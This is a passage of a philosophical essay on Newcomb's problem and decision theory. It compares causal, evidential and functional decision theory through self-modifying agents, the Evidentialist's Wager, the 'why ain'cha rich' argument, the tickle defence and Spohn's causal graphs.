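There are many more than two such end points. A causal agent will become a one-boxer for the 6 a.m. forecast if it rewrites itself at 5 a.m., but not if it waits until 7 a.m. Two causal agents that rewrite themselves at the same moment may also adopt different policies if they disagree about how common demons and predictors are. Later evidence needn't make those policies converge, because both agents will go on judging policies by their old probabilities. An evidential agent's successor will differ from all of these.

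These differences can affect how an agent fares against others long afterwards. Suppose two agents must divide $100 or get nothing. At 6 a.m., the first reads the second's program, foresees that the second's successor will accept any share, and binds itself to demand $99. If the second is a causal agent, it can't change this demand at 7 a.m., so it installs a successor that will accept the remaining dollar. If the second were instead an FDT agent that refuses such demands, the first would have foreseen the refusal and had no reason to bind itself. Agents that first meet son-of-CDT in the afternoon would find it harder to exploit, because they would have to find out what it used to be, and a causal agent has good reason to destroy those records at 7 a.m.

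## Can an agent choose which decision theory it follows?

A program that can edit itself may replace its decision procedure in a single act, but people rarely can. Someone who says she has chosen a decision theory may mean that she came to believe it after weighing the arguments, that she trained herself to act as it recommends, or that she altered herself by outside means such as a drug or hypnosis, which is roughly like giving a program new code. She has more control over some of these than others, and not all of them will change what she does when a lot of money is at stake.

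### Belief, habit and outside means

Nobody can believe a decision theory at will. Reasons for a belief are facts that count in its favour. Parfit (2001) gives the example of someone's fingerprints being on a gun. A prize for believing CDT isn't evidence that CDT is true. Suppose an evidentialist will get a million dollars if she is a sincere causal theorist by midnight. She can read the best causal theorists, avoid their critics and hope to be persuaded, but she can't simply decide to find their arguments convincing.

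Even if they convince her, she may go on acting as before. Clara, who believed CDT but followed her grandmother's rule, is an extreme example. A more ordinary one would be a philosopher who has defended one-boxing for years but can't bring herself to leave the $1,000 when she can see it and the predictor is long gone.

People have more control over their habits, though changing them takes time. In *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, John Q (2016) says that if the chance that a being like Newcomb's predictor exists is as high as one in ten, he would develop a habit of settling for enough instead of the most he can get, so that he would take only one box. If he met a predictor that never errs, this would gain him $999,000 more than taking both boxes. The habit is therefore worth $99,900 to him if the chance is one in ten, but only about $1 if it is one in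 a million, and settling for less would soon cost him more than that in ordinary life.

Habits are also most reliable when people act without thinking. In Newcomb's problem the participant has plenty of time to think, and if she still believes CDT, she has an argument for breaking her habit.

Outside means such as drugs avoid this difficulty, which is why the billionaire's contract in the toxin puzzle rules out hypnosis. The agent only has to decide to take the drug, which then produces the change. Joe's pill still made him ignore threats when he faced a bomb. But the pill gave him a disposition, and he might still have believed that people should give in to bombers. A stronger drug might change his beliefs too, but it wouldn't give him evidence for the new ones.

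### A standard for choosing standards

Suppose a woman must take one of two pills. One will make her follow CDT for the rest of her life, and the other will make her follow EDT. She will face a single Newcomb problem, for which a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy made his forecast last week. The EDT pill is worth $1,000 less than the CDT pill if she compares them by CDT, but $979,000 more if she compares them by EDT. Even if she calculates perfectly, her answer will depend on the theory she started with.

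If she sets that theory aside and asks which pill is really better, she still needs a standard for "better". A causal theorist will object to "Take the pill that the rich people took" because those people were rich before they took it. "Take the pill that will add most to what is already in the boxes" assumes CDT. If she defends one of these standards by appeal to another, she will have to defend that one as well. Either she goes on forever, or she returns to a standard she has already used, or she stops at one she has no further argument for.

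The regress needn't stop her from choosing, because she already has some way of making decisions and can use it to pick a pill. But if she picks the EDT pill this way, her choice gives her no independent support for EDT. To get that, she would have to ask which theory is true, not which would benefit her.

### Theories that tell people not to believe them

Once the agent asks which theory is true, the money is irrelevant. She still needs standards of evidence, and a sceptic can ask her to defend them, but the same is true of physicists and historians. The drawback is that she might be worse off believing the truth.

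Parfit considers this possibility in *Reasons and Persons*. He calls the self-interest theory indirectly self-defeating for someone if being disposed always to pursue her own interests would make her life go worse. The hitchhiker is one example, and the reference entry *Derek Parfit* gives a similar one, a person who would gain by becoming trustworthy. A theory is also self-effacing if it implies that people should try to believe some other theory. If the hitchhiker can become trustworthy while still thinking it foolish to keep costly promises, the self-interest theory implies only that he should change his character. If he can keep his promise only by believing it rational to do so, the theory implies that he should acquire that belief.

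Parfit denies that this shows the self-interest theory is false. The theory gives each person the aim that her life go as well as possible, but not the separate aims of always acting rationally or believing the theory. If a false belief would serve her aim better, she should expect the theory to recommend it.

Parfit also imagines that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory is true, but he knows which one is, and he causes belief in it to have bad effects. If the true theory requires people to avoid those effects, it requires them not to believe it, but it is still true. The story is far-fetched, but Parfit needs only one possible case to show that a true theory could be self-effacing.

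Someone who thinks a decision theory's only purpose is to guide people may still object to one that nobody should believe. But if beliefs about what is rational were true because they were useful, their truth could change for odd reasons. If the hitchhiker takes acting lessons and learns to lie convincingly, he no longer benefits from believing that he should pay the driver. It is hard to accept that the lessons made paying irrational when it was rational before.

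A self-effacing theory is also difficult to obey. The hitchhiker can't adopt the new belief just because it would benefit him. He would probably need a hypnotist to instill the belief and to make him forget why he wanted it.

### Verdicts about cases

Philosophers looking for the true theory mostly use their verdicts about particular cases as evidence. For example, many reject EDT because of the smoking lesion, or FDT because of Bomb. Starting from such verdicts doesn't require a decision theory, so using them as evidence seems to stop the regress.

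Unfortunately, the verdicts conflict. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, 31 per cent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21 per cent favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. One person's verdicts may also fit no single theory. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), describe two cases with a highly reliable predictor:

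| | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: take one box | 1,000,000 lives | Nothing |
| Case 1: take both | 1,000,000 lives and a stick of gum | A stick of gum |
| Case 2: take one box | 1,000,000 lives and a stick of gum | Nothing |
| Case 2: take both | 2,000,000 lives and a stick of gum | 1,000,000 lives |

MacAskill and colleagues expect most people to take one box in the first case and both in the second, although EDT favours one box in both cases and CDT favours two in both. Indifference to gum wouldn't explain the pattern, because a causal theorist who ignored the gum in the first case would have no preference between the options. In a study they ran with other researchers, people were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the stakes were higher according to EDT than according to CDT. MacAskill and colleagues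 suggest that people hedge by giving some weight to each theory, and more to whichever implies higher stakes.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues imagine that a time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and someone who could buy it is about to face a Newcomb problem with many lives at stake. By the standards of both EDT and CDT, she does better to skip the book and save the $5, though she should then take one box by EDT's standard and both by CDT's. So if she ought simply to do what the correct theory says, she shouldn't buy the book. Since refusing to buy it seems reckless, they conclude that some kind of "ought" must take account of her uncertainty about which theory is correct.

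In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected one-boxing. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential values, in lives saved, are

One box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Both boxes: 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1

By EDT, one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives, and by CDT, two-boxing is better by one life. Suppose the agent weights each difference by her confidence in the theory, and let c be her confidence in EDT. She should then take one box if

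8.8 × c > 1 × (1 − c)

which means c > 0.102. In the usual version with money, the differences are $979,000 and $1,000, so she should take one box if she is even 0.11 per cent confident in EDT.

An agent who is only 1 per cent confident in EDT would take both boxes of medicine. To change her mind, something would have to multiply the stakes for EDT by more than 0.99/0.088 = 11.25. MacAskill and colleagues point to other people who reason as she does and face similar choices. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, and that their patients will live. She doesn't cause them to do it, so they make no difference to CDT's side of the calculation. If her choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by a single percentage point, she needs only about 1,025 such people, because

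1 + 0.01 × 1,025 = 11.25

They think the future will probably contain far more than that. The multiplication works only for an altruist, since a selfish agent doesn't care what strangers find in their boxes. It also works for someone unsure between CDT and FDT.

The wager depends on comparing the stakes for two theories on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is easier here than in ethics, because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, and the agent can value lives the same way under both. This scale doesn't guarantee a win for EDT, as one of their cases shows. In it, the agent's box choices send money to a good charity, while her evil twin, who chooses as she does, sends half as much to a charity that does equal harm per dollar. Under CDT, she has $10,000 at stake whatever the twin does, but under EDT, the twin's choices cancel half the benefit of hers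 and leave only $4,800 at stake.

A more serious worry is that many people might tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they outnumbered those who choose as she does, her taking one box would be bad news about the world, and the wager would favour taking both. MacAskill and colleagues think she has no reason to expect this unless she has reason to think she is unusual.

Someone could also give EDT no confidence at all, and then the number of strangers would not matter. The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives …* argues that one clearly wrong verdict is enough to justify this. It uses XOR Blackmail, a problem much like the one about the researcher's message and the scandal, because the right answer seemed so obvious. A reader replied that by this standard no decision theory would deserve any confidence, unless we tested them only on fair problems.

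Hedging doesn't escape the regress, because weighting the theories by confidence is itself a decision rule, and the agent should be uncertain about that too. A rival rule is to follow only the theory that seems most likely, and under that rule she should take both boxes. She needs a third rule to choose between them. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. If they are right, she could be almost certain of CDT and still act as an evidentialist would throughout her life.

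### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Many people would settle the matter by looking at results. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky has a one-boxer ask a two-boxer the traditional question: if you're so rational, why ain'cha rich? He recommends finding out which agents tend to leave with the most money and working out from that what is reasonable. Weatherson gives a more careful version of the argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price (2012):

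1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that evidentialists can't support this conclusion by saying that rational agents maximise their expected return. They calculate that return from what the choice indicates, which already assumes EDT. He thinks they should instead argue that the best explanation of why followers of EDT end up richer is that EDT gives rational advice.

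Gibbard and Harper had offered another explanation in 1978. If a predictor is good at foreseeing irrational choices and rewards them, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher David Lewis gave the same answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Two-boxers didn't turn down a million dollars, because the million wasn't there when they chose.

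Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying. Causal theorists can call one-boxing irrational, since that is their view, but an evidentialist will answer that if everybody knows a choice comes with a million dollars, it is the rational choice.

Lewis had hoped to show that even evidentialists must accept that a predictor can reward irrationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people who make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, taking one box becomes excellent evidence that the million is there, which makes it rational under EDT. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If the two choices are equally good under EDT, the predictor leaves nothing, which makes two-boxing better by $1,000, so they can't be equally good. Since no such predictor is possible, Lewis called the dispute a standoff, in which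 each side can consistently keep its own view of the one-boxers' wealth.

Gibbard and Harper also had a reply that evidentialists find harder to dismiss. When both boxes are transparent, evidentialists end up poorer than people who always take one box, so if wealth is a sign of rationality, evidentialists are irrational too. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the issue as a conversation between Erica, an evidentialist, and Chloe, a causal theorist, who both played this game and found the million missing. Their friend Fred found the million in his box and left the $1,000 behind. Erica says it is unfair to compare her with Fred, because he saw a million and she saw an empty box, so they faced different choices. She thinks it is fair to compare her with Chloe in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because there they had the same evidence. Chloe objects that, even there, Erica had more money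 in front of her than Chloe did.

### Equal opportunities

Wells supports Chloe's side with a case in which an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she judges that the participant has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. One-boxers will be far richer, but nobody would conclude that one-boxing is rational. They do well because of their eyes and would have done even better by taking both boxes. Wells argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem may likewise be rewarding some feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have.

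An evidentialist can answer that people know the colour of their eyes before they choose, so taking one box gives them no further evidence about the money. Wells agrees that, for this reason, EDT recommends taking both boxes in his case. But his claim is about why the one-boxers are rich, and that doesn't depend on what they know.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get a million. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something by his own choice, but if he had been about to choose otherwise, someone would have stepped in and made him do it anyway. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that he had no opportunity to act differently. According to the paper, anyone who accepts this can't defend two-boxers by saying they lacked the opportunity to get the million.

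Wells thinks results can be good evidence when everybody has the same chances, and he has devised such a case in which evidentialists do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, but she can take it for nothing or pay $3,000, which is plainly foolish. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her not to pay, and leaves it off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide about the light. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

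If the predictor never errs, the options have these evidential values once she has looked:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for nothing | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, for example, her paying indicates that he expected her to pay. Had he expected that and the box held the bill, he would have left the light off, so she can be sure that the box holds the cheque. An evidentialist will therefore pay whether the light is on or off, and she knows this before she looks. At that point she expects paying to lose her $2,000 on average and not paying to gain her $1,000, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for nothing. On average she loses $1,000, while a causal theorist, who looks at the light and takes the box for nothing, gains $1,000. Since both had the same chance of finding the cheque, Wells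 rejects EDT.

An evidentialist could avoid the loss if she could bind herself not to pay for the box, but Wells replies that the causal theorist can't bind herself either and still does better. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that the two face the same decision problem. He distinguishes four decision problems that Wells's story could describe and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, the objection is that the evidentialist knows she will follow EDT later and the causal theorist knows she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence when deciding whether to look. Weatherson answers that they also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where the evidentialist expects a full box and the causal theorist an empty one. If that difference makes the comparison unfair, Ahmed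 can't use his own argument from the one-boxers' wealth.

Weatherson's own case avoids the objection. A player sees a fair coin land and then says "up" or "down". A demon, who has accurately predicted her strategy but can't see the coin, tries to guess how it landed. These are her payoffs:

| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
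| Tails, "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "down" | 44 | 0 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says "down" because she expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess right, which gets her 44. Her answers therefore reveal how the coin landed, and she averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42. An agent who follows Gallow's form of CDT says "up" after tails as well. Her answers reveal nothing about the coin, so the demon guesses at random and she averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40)/4 = 127.

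Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT. If the prize of 400 were below 60, the evidentialist would do better on average, but a player can win that prize only after heads, when the two theories agree. So which theory gets better results can depend on a number that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. He concludes that evidentialists can't coherently argue from results. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can, because they already judge an act by the policy it belongs to.

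To compare the winnings more fairly, Gallow's Chloe proposes evaluating both choices over the same long run of games, with the million present as often as a two-boxer would find it. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the million would be there in 10 per cent of games, so one-boxing would average $100,000, $1,000 less than two-boxing.

Erica tests this proposal on another game. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects a player not to choose. If Chloe takes the black door, she averages $20, when the white door would have averaged $80 in the same games. If she takes the white door, the reverse is true, so Chloe's proposal makes both choices irrational. After trying several repairs, Chloe decides to judge a choice's rationality by how much wealth it creates in the long run, not by how much the chooser ends up with. By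 that measure, a two-boxer creates $1,000 and a one-boxer gives it up. Erica can reject the measure, because she thinks a choice deserves credit for the million it indicates.

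## If an agent's dispositions are already fixed, is anything left to decide?

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how many boxes a person facing Newcomb's problem should take, but both assume that she has a choice. A good predictor seems to threaten that assumption. If he knew an hour ago how many boxes she would take, perhaps she was already bound to take that number, and advice now comes too late.

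### The argument that there is no choice

We can set out this worry in steps:

1. A predictor can reliably foresee a person's choice only if something about her, such as a disposition, has settled it before he makes his forecast.
2. If something about her has already settled the choice, she can't choose anything else.
3. It makes sense to ask what someone should do only if she can do more than one thing.
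4. So nobody who faces a reliable predictor can sensibly ask how many boxes to take. She can only find out what kind of person she already is, and be glad or sorry about it.

People who argue like this disagree about how predictable a person must be before the question disappears. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977) called the question of what to do "idle" if a person's earlier character determines her choice. Mackie made a weaker claim for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine the choice, so that the predictor sometimes errs. John Pollock (2010) thought that anyone who really had a choice should take both boxes, but that whatever property the predictor relies on may force a person to take only one, even if she thinks she is choosing. Neal finds this strange because, if the property makes her choice involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

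On a stronger version, a person has no free will over an act if somebody can predict it better than chance however hard she tries to stop him. Her husband may know which shoe she puts on first, but that doesn't count against her freedom, because she isn't trying to surprise him. If she stood to win $100,000 by surprising him, and he was still right three mornings out of four for a month, she evidently wasn't free to choose the shoe.

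A sorted Prisoner's Dilemma shows which choice follows from this version. An algorithm uses years of observations to class people as cooperators or defectors, then pairs each person with someone of the same class. If both members of a pair cooperate, each gets $100. If only one defects, she gets $200 and the other gets nothing. If both defect, neither gets anything. If a woman's partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth $100 × q to her and defecting is worth $200 × q, so by causal reasoning defecting is never worse for her than cooperating.

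But cooperators do far better on average. Suppose the algorithm is right about 99 per cent of people of each type, an invented figure. If she cooperates, the chance that her partner does too is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802, so she can expect $98.02. If she defects, the chance that her partner cooperates is only 0.0198, so she can expect $3.96.

On the free-will view, these averages give her no reason to cooperate. If she is free, she can and should behave like a cooperator for years, then defect at the last moment. If she isn't free, she can only hope that she is a cooperator. If she doesn't know whether she is free, she should still defect, because defecting is better if she is free and she has no choice if she isn't. By the same reasoning, she should take both of Newcomb's boxes.

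This last argument assumes that free people should defect, which evidentialists deny. They think free people should also use the figures of $98.02 and $3.96 to decide. The proposed test of freedom also gives an odd result in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers want the predictor to be right about them, so his success with them is no evidence that they couldn't have surprised him if they had tried.

### Prediction without a settled choice

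A predictor can do much better than chance even if nothing has settled what any particular person will do. In one of Neal's examples, every participant uses a chance device, which gives half of them a 0.8 probability of taking one box and the other half a probability of 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right 80 per cent of the time, although he doesn't know how anyone's device will come out. This isn't a proper Newcomb problem, though, because a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that he expected her to take one box, and her act then tells her nothing more about his prediction.

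Neal thinks that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage a real Newcomb problem today by predicting people's choices from the groups they belong to. Groups differ in almost everything, so they probably also differ in how often their members take one box. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who go to different churches and read different books. A predictor with the church membership lists or the library's records could be right 80 per cent of the time if, say, four-fifths of one group took one box and four-fifths of the other took both. One person in five would still choose differently from most of her group, but 80 per cent is far above the 50.05 per cent at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

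In his "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor doesn't examine the participant at all. Suppose a woman in Toronto knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the city's adults would take one box. The predictor has found out which by sampling, and he fills everybody's opaque box if one-boxers are in the majority. She starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and she regards herself as a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, she should put the probability that most others would do the same at

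(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet either everybody finds the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal thinks she should take both boxes. Whether or not he is right, the predictor filled or emptied her box without learning anything about her, so the predictor's success can't show that her choice wasn't up to her.

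He recommends two-boxing in the Norwegian and Italian town as well. He thinks that if a resident knew every causal link between her choice and the forecast, it would be clear that she should take both boxes, whatever the links were, and so she should also take both if she doesn't know them. Ahmed rejects an argument of this type from Pollock because once she learns the links, her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, which makes it a different problem. This is the usual disagreement between causal and evidential theorists, and both sides assume that she can choose.

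### Determined choices and the Idle Argument

Suppose a woman's character and surroundings settle exactly what she will do. Compatibilists think she may still choose freely. They point out that "she can't choose anything else" can mean either that she certainly won't, given everything about her and her situation, or that something would stop her if she tried. The first is true, but nothing would stop her from taking both boxes if she decided to, and her decision depends on what she makes of the reasons. Similarly, a clerk who knows that his judge never convicts on weak evidence may correctly predict an acquittal, but the judge still reaches her verdict by weighing the evidence, and we can still ask whether she weighed it well.

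A person can listen to an argument that she is about to decide badly and change her mind because of it. Advice about what she should do appeals to that ability, which she has even if somebody could have foreseen her response. An opponent may say that "should" requires more than working through a problem to reach an answer, since a calculator does that too and nobody asks whether it should have chosen a different answer. But a calculator can't reconsider its answer because of an argument, as a person can.

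The argument also proves too much. If determinism is true, earlier events settle all our choices, whether or not anyone predicts them, so by this argument it would make no sense to ask whether to look before crossing the road. It would also make no sense to advise people to bind themselves before the predictor arrives, because their characters already settle whether they will take that advice.

The step from "already settled" to "no point in deliberating" resembles an ancient puzzle called the Idle Argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. Someone says to a sick man:

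1. If fate has it that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has it that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has it one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he rejected this argument because he held that fate settles many outcomes together with the things they depend on. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if the sick man is fated to recover, he may recover only because he calls a doctor. The student who thought studying was pointless, because she would either pass or fail, made the same mistake.

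His answer explains why a person with a fixed character still has a reason to deliberate. Even if she is going to take one box, she might not take it without deliberating, because her character may produce the act through her deliberation.

Chrysippus's answer to the Idle Argument gives a causal theorist no reason to take one box. A one-boxer might appeal to it because the two-boxer's claim that the million is there or not, however many boxes she takes, sounds like the Idle Argument. But the doctor helps to cure the patient, whereas taking one box does not help to put the million in the box.

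### Identical programs

One-boxers have a stronger case in a version of the twins' dilemma where the two players always make the same choice. Two copies of a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input, run far apart and receive identical inputs. Each copy wants money only for itself and can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Since the copies can't choose differently, either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000.

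The causal argument for taking both boxes implies that each copy should keep the $1,000. If a copy thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will send the million, it values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. But a copy that knows the set-up can be certain that it will receive a million if it sends one, so $10,000 is an odd value to put on sending.

Both copies still have something to decide even if their choice is already settled, because the program must work through its reasoning to reach an output, and different reasoning might have led to a different one. Suppose somebody stored a third copy on Monday and runs it on the same inputs after the other two have chosen on Friday. It will do what they did. A one-boxer can say that the program's choice on Friday settles what the stored copy would always have done, without changing anything about Monday. Similarly, people in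 a deterministic world settle what happens by choosing, even though they can't make the future different from what it was always going to be.

Suppose both copies keep the $1,000. The causal theorist holds the distant copy's act fixed, so he denies that it would have sent the million if this one had, while the one-boxer holds fixed that the programs are the same and concludes that it would have. Given the program and its inputs, neither copy could have sent the money, so both theorists are reasoning about something impossible, a difficulty Schwarz raised for FDT. Still, the one-boxer's answer seems more natural to me here, because the only thing the story guarantees is that the copies are the same.

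A causal agent can't reach that answer by wondering which copy it is, because keeping the $1,000 leaves either copy $1,000 richer and has no effect on what the other chooses. The case for one-boxing is weaker if the copies receive different inputs. For example, if one copy sees a light indicating that the other has already chosen, the two are no longer in the same situation and may act differently.

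### What an agent can learn from its own act

People don't have exact copies, but they know a lot about their own motives. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. A woman who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion and that her health is at risk. Smoking would give her no further evidence of either, so even an evidentialist can allow her to smoke for pleasure. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the craving, or "tickle", that reveals the lesion.

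The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised this defence in the early 1980s, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out his argument. Eells assumes that whatever lies behind both a rational agent's act and the forecast can affect her act only through her beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of these, A the act, and S the presence of the million. Once she knows T,

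P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Her motives are then said to "screen off" the forecast from the act, because she learns nothing more about the box by acting. The million is equally probable whichever act she chooses, so EDT, like CDT, favours taking both boxes. On this account, the only thing left for a woman with fixed dispositions to decide is whether to take the extra $1,000.

Brian Skyrms objected that she may never reach this point. She has to deliberate to find out which act her motives will lead her to choose. At first she is undecided, so her act would be good evidence and one-boxing looks better. This makes her more confident that she will take one box. The more confident she is, the less evidence her act would give her, and the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing shrinks. One-boxing looks better only while this gap is above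 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. In Skyrms's model, she stops deliberating when the gap reaches 0.001 and the options look equally good. She is then almost certain that she will take one box. If she had started out confident enough of taking both boxes, she would have become certain of it.

Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop deliberating when the options look equally good. As long as her act would still be evidence about what is in the box, she can learn more about herself by thinking further. If she does, the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing starts to look better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict, but only for someone who expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

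Neal disputes Eells's assumption that a common cause can work only through beliefs and desires, arguing that it might also affect which decision rule a person uses. In his version of the smoking lesion problem, everybody wants to smoke, and everybody knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. A randomized trial has confirmed this. Interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers, so the best explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule like CDT, which recommends smoking. A woman in this situation can't tell from her desire to smoke whether she has the lesion, because everybody has that desire, but her decision to smoke is evidence that she does.

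Eells argued that a common cause can't work this way among rational people, because they all use the correct rule. Neal answers that this is true only if none of them makes a mistake about decision theory, and decades of argument over Newcomb's problem suggest that some people do. Perfectly rational participants would also all make the same choice, so predicting it would take no skill. Ahmed objects on a different ground: a lesion must also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule can't explain that. His objection doesn't apply if everyone in the story has heard of the correlation.

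An evidentialist should apparently abstain in this case, because smoking would be a sign that she is more likely to get cancer. Neal thinks she should smoke. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who don't. Hardly anyone would then try to avoid cancer by doing things that seemed irrational to them.

He also argues that EDT gives absurd advice if she can pay for a test that reveals whether she has the lesion, because it would tell her to buy the test and then smoke whatever the result. But an evidentialist who thinks ahead would refuse the test and abstain, just as she would rather not see into a transparent box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population has the lesion, including 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of abstainers. The lesion always causes cancer, which lowers her utility by 100, and smoking raises it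 by 1. Abstaining without a test then has an expected utility of −10. If taking the test is no evidence of a lesion, being tested and then smoking has an expected utility of −50 + 1 = −49, even if the test is free. Advising her to refuse a free test may be just as hard to defend.

### The decision as the common cause

Spohn agrees with Eells that something in the participant's mind connects her act with the forecast, but he thinks it can be the decision itself. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain the one-boxers' wealth by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but this reply eventually came to sound self-pitying to him. He now defends one-boxing within causal decision theory.

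He makes his case with graphs, in which an arrow normally means that one thing directly influences another. An ordinary decision graph shows the agent's acts and the events that matter to her, but leaves out her decision. What he calls a reflexive graph includes the decision as a separate item, made up of the beliefs and desires that lead her to intend a certain act. He compares four graphs of Newcomb's problem:

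| Graph | Arrows | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual version | Act → money; forecast → money | Both boxes |
| Ordinary, with a backward arrow | Act → forecast; act → money; forecast → money | One box |
| Reflexive, with a hidden common cause | Hidden cause → forecast; hidden cause → decision; decision → act; act → money; forecast → money | Both boxes |
| Reflexive, with the decision as common cause | Decision → forecast; decision → act; act → money; forecast → money | One box |

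The graph with the hidden cause represents Eells's view. In the last graph, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in, with no backward causation, so a causal theorist has an ordinary causal reason to decide that way.

Spohn derives the graph with the backward arrow from this last one in two steps. He first removes the decision. The act and the forecast are still correlated, so he needs an arrow between them. He then deletes any arrow into the act, because an agent who is choosing treats her act as up to her. If the new arrow ran from the forecast to the act, in order of time, this step would delete it, and the graph would no longer show their correlation. He therefore draws it from the act to the forecast. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for the removed decision and doesn't mean that the act causes the forecast.

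He draws it that way because a decision can have side effects before or after the act. If a scanner read the decision shortly after she took the box, the arrow would run forward in time and remain after the second step. He sees no reason to treat an earlier reading differently, since the decision causes it in the same way.

His three stories about smoking show that this doesn't make him an evidentialist. If smoking causes cancer, people shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, they may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so won't smoke. Only the last story resembles his account of Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who ignored the tickle defence would abstain in all three.

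Spohn's account works best for the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. A participant in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has filled them, so she seems able to decide only when it is too late. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along by being rational, and that the predictor noticed she was consistently rational. On this view, she discovers her commitment by deliberating. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people have held for years without considering the question. He admits that it sounds strange to have decided something without thinking about it, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

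Neal objected that people do reconsider and reach new conclusions. Spohn allows for some of this. A woman may sincerely decide to marry a man and, two weeks later, decide against it for good reasons. An observer can say that she decided twice. But if she had expected the second decision when she made the first, the first wouldn't have been a real decision.

That is a reasonable account of broken engagements, but it doesn't help a woman who is still undecided when she reaches the boxes. Her decision then comes after the forecast and can't cause it, so by Spohn's own graphs she should take both. If she does discover an old commitment, that earlier decision caused the forecast, and nothing she does in front of the boxes did. At that point she has nothing left to decide, much as Mackie thought. Unlike Mackie, though, Spohn holds that she did make a decision earlier, that we can ask whether it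 was rational, and that one-boxing was rational because it brought her the million.

### When the predictor runs a simulation

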